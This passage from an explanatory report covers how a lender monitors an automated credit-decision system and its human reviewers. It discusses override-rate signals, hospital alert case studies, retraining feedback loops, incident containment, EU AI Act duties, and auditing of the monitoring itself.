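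This matters beyond the 40 extra overrides, because the system decides most confident cases without a reviewer. If its confident recommendations have got worse in the files reviewers see, they have probably also got worse in the files nobody opens. The lender should sample unreviewed decisions now instead of waiting for the next scheduled sample.

The system may not have got worse, though. A new version might give 0.92 to cases that used to get 0.86, which would move harder cases into the upper band. The equal band sizes in the table are some evidence against this, but the lender can test it directly by running its 500 fixed applications through both versions. Alternatively, reviewers may be checking confident recommendations more carefully, perhaps after a training session, and catching errors they used to miss. Seeded cases would show whether their catch rate had risen.

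### Reading the signals together

No single signal is enough to identify a cause, but a combination of signals can narrow the list of possible causes. The last column of this table refers to recommendations that the lender has checked by blind second review.

| Likely cause | Inputs | Override rate | Review time | Reason codes | Errors in sampled recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed population | Several related inputs move together | Rises, mainly for the new applicants | Longer for the new applicants | More "system lacks this information" | Rise among the new applicants |
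| New model version | Steady, but scores jump on the release date | Jumps up or down on that date | Little change | Mix changes suddenly | Change on that date in many kinds of case |
| Tired reviewers | Steady | Falls, especially late in the day | Shorter | More blanks and "other" | Steady, but reviewers catch fewer |
| Changed policy | Steady | Jumps, mostly in one direction | Longer at first | One code grows quickly | Rise under the new policy, steady under the old one |
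| Broken data feed | One input jumps, often to zero or blank | Rises if reviewers see the original documents | Longer | More "data wrong" | Rise where that input matters |

These are starting points for an investigation. Two changes in the same week can produce a mixture that matches no row.

#### A changed population or a broken feed

Both causes change the inputs. The quickest way to tell them apart is to compare the stored inputs with the original documents in about 50 files. If the system recorded an income of zero and the payslip shows $3,000, the data feed is broken, as it was at the child-welfare hotline when zeros replaced real data.

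A third possibility is that the feed is accurate but the meaning of its data has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit score that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new company enters the market and checks everyone's credit record for its advertising, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The stored number would still match the credit bureau's record, so to find the cause, someone has to ask why enquiries rose for everyone at once.

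#### A new model or a new policy

A change to the system and a change in the lender's policy can each make overrides jump on a particular date while the inputs stay steady. The lender can tell them apart by rerunning a fixed set of applications through the system, because a policy change alone leaves those recommendations as they were. The lender can also judge one sample of recommendations against both the old and the new policy. If the recommendations fail only under the new policy, the system needs an update to match it.

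#### Tired reviewers or a better system

Suppose the override rate falls from 8% to 5%, while reviewers still wrongly change 2.2% of right recommendations. Either of these changes would produce the fall:

| | At the start | Better system | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Override rate | 8% | 5% | 5% |
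| Wrong final decisions | 6% | 4% | 9% |

The override rates are the same, but one lender makes more than twice as many wrong decisions as the other. A blind second review would tell the two lenders apart because it directly measures the figures in the first and last rows. Shorter review times would not, since better recommendations may also be quicker to check.

#### When reason codes are empty

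The reason-code column is useful only if reviewers fill it in honestly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden drug warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and the most common choice, "physician approved override", gave no medical reason. Staff typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters such as a single repeated letter. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise override comments, which could save an analyst time but cannot supply missing reasons.

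### Two hospital alerts that misfired

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses reported that there were too many. The software scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks before the pause.

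*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later reconstructed the numbers for Michigan and three other health systems, aligning the weeks by each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
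| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A week after the first case, the share of patients with an alert had risen to 10.6%, from between 8.5% and 9.6% over the previous nine weeks. The number of alerts still looked ordinary because the hospitals had fewer patients. A control chart based on those earlier nine weeks would have set its upper limit at about 10.3% and raised an alarm that week, at least a week before Michigan paused the alerts. That calculation pools 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's figures would have been noisier.

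The patient population had changed because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can overwhelm nurses, and existing sepsis procedures, which assumed a bacterial infection, may not suit patients with COVID-19.

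The second case began with a change of policy. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these were stable, and three had risen sharply.

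One of the three warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. A technical team found no faulty logic and no software change over the period. Interviews with staff then turned up an explanation. At about that time, the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and started requiring staff to mask only around high-risk patients.

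The masking change applied across the organisation, so it can't fully explain why one site produced most of the overrides. That site had more complex patients and many new nurses, who regarded infection surveillance as somebody else's job. The alert had begun as a tool for infection-control administrators, and the team recommended sending it only to them, without interrupting anyone.

The override rate alone would not have revealed this, because staff overrode the three rising alerts 95.3% of the time and the eight stable ones 95.0% of the time. The problem showed in the growing number of overrides, which is a good reason to plot counts as well as rates.

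### Finding process breakdown

The software in these hospital cases ran as designed. Process breakdown leaves different traces, mostly in the times and account names attached to each record. The lender can search for five common kinds.

| Breakdown | Query in words | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed queue | Find cases that left the review queue without a completed review after someone changed an input, the loan type or the routing flag | The applicant switched to a loan that needs no review |
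| Burst of approvals | Find runs of ten or more approvals by one reviewer, each saved within five seconds of the last | The reviewer read the files earlier and saved the decisions together |
| Shared account | Find accounts with active reviews of two files at once, logins from two places, or decisions outside the person's shift | One person had two windows open or swapped shifts |
| Late review | Find reviews completed after the payment or letter that put the decision into effect | Two computers' clocks disagree |
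| Gap in the log | Find missing sequence numbers, and hours with far fewer records than the same hour in recent weeks | A public holiday or planned maintenance |

**Bypassed queues** often result from working conditions. Many hospitals keep drugs in automated cabinets, where an "override" means taking a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links unnecessary overrides to queues, poor training and confusion about when staff may use them. If the lender's bypassed cases cluster on busy afternoons, adding reviewers may help more than reprimanding staff.

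**Bursts** of saved decisions are easy to check against the times the reviewer opened the files. A reviewer who saved ten decisions at noon may have done the work properly if they opened each file for several minutes during the morning. If they opened all ten in the same minute, they did not do it properly, because opening the required documents takes at least 40 seconds per file, or nearly seven minutes for ten.

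**Shared accounts** can make several other signals unreliable. If three people use R07's login, its override rate, review times and seeded-case results don't measure any one person's work. A high caseload doesn't prove sharing, because one person spending just under seven minutes on each file could complete 900 reviews in about 103 hours, which fits into a working month. Overlapping reviews from different devices are much stronger evidence, but the lender can find them only if each record includes a device and session number, which the car-loan record lacked.

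Late reviews that all lag by exactly one hour point to a clock error, probably from daylight saving time. If the delays vary, the lender should examine how the reviewers made their decisions. With a usual override rate of 8%, the chance of finding no overrides in 90 late reviews is 0.92^90, or about one in 1,800. In that case, the reviewers were probably completing paperwork for decisions they could no longer change.

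Gaps in the log are easiest to find when it is busy. The lender receives about 14 applications an hour on average, and at that rate only about one hour in a million would have none by chance. At four in the morning, when it might expect one application an hour, an empty hour is normal. Sequence numbers help find gaps at quiet times, and reconciling the log with the loan system finds cases that never received a number.

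### Retraining on overrides

Once the lender has found drift, it can retrain the system on recent decisions. Those decisions include reviewers' corrections, which the system can learn from, but they also include mistakes that reviewers missed or introduced.

If a retrained system reproduced its reviewers' final decisions perfectly, and the next 3,000 reviewed cases were just like the last 3,000, the results would be very different for the two kinds of lender compared in the discussion of human review.

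| | Weaker system, better reviewers | Stronger system, worse reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations before retraining | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong recommendations after retraining | 180 | 240 |
| Override rate before retraining | 8% | 8% |
| Override rate after retraining | 0% | 0% |

Retraining helps the first lender but doubles the second lender's errors. Overrides disappear in both cases because the system now makes the same mistakes as its reviewers. A manager who judged the new version by its override rate would conclude that retraining had worked for both lenders.

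Bias can move into the system in the same way. If reviewers approve group B's recommended declines half as often as group A's, the retrained system will learn the difference. The gap will then disappear from the override rates and show up in the system's recommendations.

The 7,000 applications that nobody reviewed are a further problem, because their final decisions are the system's own recommendations. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own labels. An image classifier was retrained 90 times and labelled either 50% or 80% of the new images itself. Its tendency to label too many pictures as dogs grew in both cases, and faster with 80%. Overall accuracy still rose, by 2.4% and 1.6%, because the training set had grown tenfold, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the growing bias.

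People's corrections are not fully independent of the system either. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes how AI suggestions influence the people who check them, whose answers then train the next system. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when doctors act on an imperfect prediction, they change what happens to the patient, and therefore the data for the next model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites evidence that retraining on the full history holds up better than updating on recent data alone. For the lender, older records may include decisions that people made before the system existed.

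#### Which overrides to learn from

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts doctors' overrides into five types, each calling for a different response. The types are fairly easy to adapt to lending.

| Why the reviewer overrode | Example at the lender | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Knew something the system didn't | The applicant's contract ends in six weeks | Give the system that input |
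| Judged the same facts differently | The reviewer considers the debts too high | Use the case for retraining |
| Had a practical constraint | A document could not arrive before the deadline | Leave the case out of the training data |
| Followed a rule | Policy bars lending during bankruptcy proceedings | Program the rule |
| Lacked the skill to act on the advice | The reviewer can't read business accounts | Train the reviewer |

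The last type can cause a system to stop giving good advice. In Singh and colleagues' example, 35 of 50 doctors override a recommended heart drug because they are unsure how to prescribe it. A system that treats every override as a correction will count these as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this failure suppression bias. Agreement can also mislead, because someone who accepts 95% of recommendations out of habit provides almost no information about whether the recommendations are right.

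The scheme came from work in a live health-care deployment, but Singh and colleagues had not yet reported a test of its predictions. It also requires inferring each override's type from patterns in the data, because few people will select "I don't know how to do this" from a menu.

#### Judging the retrained system

The lender needs answers that neither the old system nor its reviewers influenced. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) suggests how much this can matter. In its experiment, 51 school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI system. When their answers were scored against the public database whose labels had also trained the AI, its help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of radiologists then graded the same X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's answers.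 Measured against the panel's grades for the 27 images it could classify clearly, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't prove that the original benefit was false, because the panel's members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and the smaller set of images made any gain harder to detect. But a person who agrees with the AI's mistake is marked correct whenever the answer key contains the same mistake, and the lender's final decisions can contain the AI's mistakes in the same way.

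The lender should therefore record whether each training label came from a blind second review, an ordinary review or the system itself. It should keep several hundred blind-reviewed cases out of training and run both the old and new versions on them before the switch. If the new version agrees with the reviewers more often but breaches the lending policy just as often, it has learned the reviewers' habits.

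## Responding to an alert

Suppose the lender's supplier releases version 4.3 of the credit model on 10 November. Twelve days later an alert goes off because reviewers are approving far more of the applications that the model recommended declining than usual, and in many of their notes they report that the system counted a joint debt twice. By then version 4.3 has handled 4,000 applications, and the lender has declined 1,300 of them, about 100 more than it normally would.

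The work goes best in this order:

1. **Confirm that the data are right.** An analyst recalculates the override rate from the raw records, leaves out seeded cases and opens ten of the files. This should take hours, not days.
2. **Protect the people affected now.** The lender holds back unsent refusal letters and stops the system from deciding similar applications alone.
3. **Find the cause.** Staff compare the records with the known patterns of drift and process breakdown, and run the same applications through the old and new versions.
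4. **Correct past decisions.** The lender finds everyone whom the fault affected and decides their cases again.
5. **Change the system or the process.** The supplier repairs the model, and the lender tests it before letting it decide alone again.

The lender should protect people before looking for the cause of an alert, because finding the cause can take weeks and the system decides more than 200 applications a day without a reviewer. If a mistake could make someone lose their home, this protection should start while the analyst is still checking the data.

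Staff should save the faulty version of the system, its settings and its logs before repairing anything. NIST advises organisations to preserve such material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. This material is easy to lose because the quickest repair is often to overwrite the software.

### Who can stop automated decisions

NIST also advises organisations to decide in advance who may bypass or switch off a system, at what threshold, and what will replace it in the meantime. That person needs the power to do it themselves. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A compliance officer who has to ask the model team to switch the system off lacks those means.

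The model team should be able to stop the system too, because it will often notice a fault first. But it may have recommended the update and promised savings from it, which would give it reasons to hope the alert is false. The lender could let either the head of the model team or the compliance officer stop automated decisions without the other's approval, but require both to agree before restarting them. Each needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and someone should occasionally test the switch that stops the system.

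An unnecessary stop costs this lender little, since it delays only about ten applications an hour.

### Choosing how to contain the fault

| Measure | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Send more cases to reviewers | It works whatever the cause, if the lender can tell which cases are at risk | Overloaded reviewers miss more errors |
| Raise the confidence threshold for skipping review | It is quick, and works if wrong recommendations score lower than right ones | Errors with very high scores still get through |
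| Return to an earlier version | It keeps decisions moving if an update caused the fault | It doesn't help if the applicants changed, and it brings back faults that the update had fixed |
| Stop automated decisions | It is the safest choice when the harm is serious or nobody knows how far the fault extends | Applicants wait, and a backlog builds up |

For the joint-debt fault, the lender should return to version 4.2 if the supplier still offers it. Going back would not have fixed the errors on self-employed applicants, because the applicants had changed, not the model. A slightly higher threshold wouldn't have helped much either, since many of those wrong recommendations had scores around 0.97, so those cases had to go to reviewers.

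Deciding how many cases to send is harder, because sending more can make decisions worse if reviewers have to rush. At the lender with the weaker system and better reviewers, the reviewers catch 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly change 2.2% of right ones. Its 3,000 reviewed cases end in 180 wrong decisions and its 5,000 confident unreviewed cases in about 400, or 580 in all. Suppose it sends all 8,000 to the same 12 people, and the rush halves their catch rate to 30%. They now miss 490 of the 700 wrong recommendations and wrongly change about 160 right ones. The total rises to roughly 650, despite the large amount of staff time spent on the extra reviews. Those reviews would reduce wrong decisions only if the catch rate stayed above about 40%.

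The halving is an assumption, but the danger is well known. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, notes repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and says it can exist long before any visible failure. Neither paper gives a caseload at which it begins, so the lender should keep running seeded cases during the emergency and watch the catch rate.

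Sending reviewers only the 1,000 cases from self-employed applicants adds about 83 cases per month to each reviewer's workload. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, they correct about 170 of the 280 errors in these cases and introduce about 16 new ones.

### What checking costs, and how often to do it

Reviewing all 5,000 unreviewed high-confidence decisions at ten minutes a file takes about 830 hours a month, the work of five or six full-time employees. A sample of 300 takes 50 hours, or 100 if two people judge each file.

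| What the lender reviews | Hours | Errors found | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 833 | 400 | 2.1 |
| The 1,000 about self-employed applicants | 167 | 280 | 0.6 |
| The other 4,000 | 667 | 120 | 5.6 |

It is worth spending 5.6 hours to find an error among the other 4,000 decisions only if the error does enough harm. The time is probably justified for a large loan that someone can't afford, but probably not for a small loan decision that the lender would gladly correct on appeal.

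The lender can set alert levels by the same reasoning, responding faster to more severe alerts and running more expensive checks less often.

| Level | Example | Response | Routine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | The system decides a home-secured loan without the required review | Stop that type of decision the same day | Software checks every case daily |
| Serious | The sampled error rate is clearly above the 2% limit | Contain the fault within two working days | People review 300 files a month |
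| Minor | An override chart crosses its limit, but the files look sound | Find the cause within two weeks | Software updates the charts monthly |

A longer interval between checks lets a fault affect more people before anyone notices it. At an error rate of 8%, a fault that starts just after a monthly check produces about 400 wrong decisions before the next one. Four weekly samples of 75 take the same 50 hours in total as the monthly check. Weekly sampling would almost certainly reveal an error rate of 20% within a week, but a single week's sample could easily miss a rise from 3% to 8%.

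These levels are a starting point, since Rao and colleagues list the right frequency of monitoring among the field's unsettled questions. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* recommends a baseline frequency that increases automatically after events a fixed schedule would not adjust for, such as a model change, a new product or a jump in overrides. The article also warns that growth can reduce the share of decisions people review. If AI raises a team's output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while reviewers still read 100, that share falls from 10% to 2%, although the organisation can still say that people check its decisions. An organisation that cuts its checks on purpose should be able to produce the evidence that justified the cut.

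### Tracing the affected decisions and putting them right

The lender can use the version field in the decision records to find the 4,000 applications that went through version 4.3. Searching by date is less reliable, because a supplier may release an update gradually and some applications that arrived on 9 November got their recommendation on the 10th. If the lender never stored the version, it has to treat every applicant from that period as possibly affected.

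Suppose 400 of the 1,300 people the lender declined had a joint debt. Software reruns their frozen applications with each debt counted once, and the recommendation changes to "approve" for 110. Reviewers who haven't seen the first decision then decide those cases again. They approve 95 and decline 15 for other reasons, such as a contract about to end.

The lender should search the approvals as well. A borrower whose debts appeared twice as large as they were may have got a smaller loan or a higher interest rate, and is unlikely to complain because she doesn't know that anything went wrong.

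The 95 should get an offer. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by then, and the lender could reasonably pay them the difference. The 15 need a new letter, since the first one probably gave their debts as the reason. Borrowers with worse terms should get corrected terms and a refund of the extra interest.

The lender should keep these corrections out of the override rate. Otherwise 95 late approvals would look like a burst of disagreement with the system.

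Process faults often predate the alert. The letter program that allowed only one letter per application failed to send ten notices in the month the lender checked. If the program has been running for 14 months, at that rate about 140 people may never have learned why the lender refused them. A late notice doesn't undo a missed legal deadline, but the applicant can still use it if the lender counts her time to contest the decision from the date of the new letter.

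### Suspension and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority.

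Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. That exception refers only to monitoring, so a lender shouldn't assume it covers suspension or reporting.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts only those that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region. The double-counted debts would probably not qualify unless they mainly affected one protected group.

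The draft defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. The provider then has up to 15 days to report to the authority, or two days for a widespread infringement, and may send an incomplete report first. If the provider doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer.

A quick repair can conflict with one of those duties. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider that is investigating to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes and edited logs as possible alterations. A lender that has taken over the provider's duties should therefore inform the authority before it returns to an earlier version or changes a threshold, though stopping the system without changing it leaves the evidence intact.

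For credit scoring, the Article 26 duties start on 2 December 2027. The start date for incident reports under Article 73 is less clear. The amended text on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date also given on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The bank's date is probably right in practice, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and until they apply, no lending system has that legal status. The bank's page still lists the incident guidance as a draft.

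### When the supplier holds the logs

Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A lender whose supplier runs the model may therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to investigate a fault. If the supplier doesn't answer, the lender could also become responsible for the supplier's reporting duties without having the records needed to carry them out.

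The lender can prevent much of this by storing its own copy of what it sent and what came back, including the version and the score. The contract should also require a daily export of logs, access within a day of an incident, warning before updates, and continued access to the previous version.

If an alert arrives before any of this is in place, the lender should ask the supplier in writing to preserve the logs, since routine deletion may already have begun. Meanwhile, it can send frozen applications through the live service and change one input at a time, which would show that a joint debt counts double even if the supplier reveals nothing. If the lender can't tell which cases are at risk, it should stop using the system for every case that might be affected. NIST advises organisations to plan for failures of third-party systems and to retire systems whose risks exceed the limits they have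 set.

### When a measure becomes a target

If a manager responds to an alert about a low override rate by requiring reviewers to override at least 8% of recommendations, they will do so even when it means changing correct ones. Suppose reviewers see 3,000 recommendations a month, so they must override at least 240, and a better model cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 300 to 60. Even if reviewers catch all 60 errors, they must also change at least 180 correct recommendations.

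The manager does have a real problem to solve, because agreeing is less work than checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe when a rational reviewer will accept a recommendation without working through the case:

system's chance of being right ≥ reviewer's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a reviewer gains five points for a right answer, loses five for a wrong one, and loses one for reading the file. If she would be right 93% of the time after reading the file, she will accept recommendations without reading it from any system that is right at least 83% of the time. She understands how accurate the system is, but checking would not raise her expected score.

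Holstein and colleagues tested two bonus schemes with 180 people, who each labelled 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned six pence per correct label and no bonus. A second earned three pence per correct label, plus another three for each one they got right on their own. A third also earned three pence, but received a six-pence bonus for independent work only where the AI's confidence was low. Maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group. The second group's flat bonus led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good answers, while the third group's targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results.

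An override quota is cruder than the flat bonus, which required a right answer and also paid people who ended up agreeing with the AI, so a quota is unlikely to work better. However, the bonus results come from people labelling images for pennies and may not apply to salaried staff deciding loans. The targeted bonus also depends on good confidence scores. At the lender, it would have steered reviewers away from the self-employed applicants, because the AI's wrong recommendations for them had high scores. Paying for accuracy doesn't always work either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings did not raise people's overall accuracy, with or without AI help.

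Managers can game measures, as banks did in the 1990s when they lowered their override counts by leaving out borderline cases. A lender can improve its notice figures by sending uninformative letters on time, or its alert figures by widening the limits on its charts. The best protection is to use the override rate as a reason to review case files and to keep it out of targets and pay. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

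### Auditing the monitoring

Someone outside the lending and model teams should check the monitoring itself, preferably an external auditor whom those teams neither choose nor pay. The auditor can draw the random sample, recalculate the override rate from the raw log, and compare the log with the hashes the lender sent out each day. They can also test the alarm by adding 20 refusals without notices to a copy of the records and seeing whether the software finds them.

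The auditor should then trace real alerts through to their outcome. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* suggests asking what happened when performance moved outside its limits, and an organisation that only reports reviewing 10% of decisions cannot answer this. Insurance examiners in the United States may soon ask something similar. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, says they may request an insurer's monitoring thresholds and audit records. In March 2026, 12 states were piloting a tool for such examinations.

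Suppose the lender's list shows 18 alerts for the year, but the auditor applies the original limits to the raw records and gets 25. The auditor should find out who changed the limits, when, and whether that person's bonus depended on the number of alerts.
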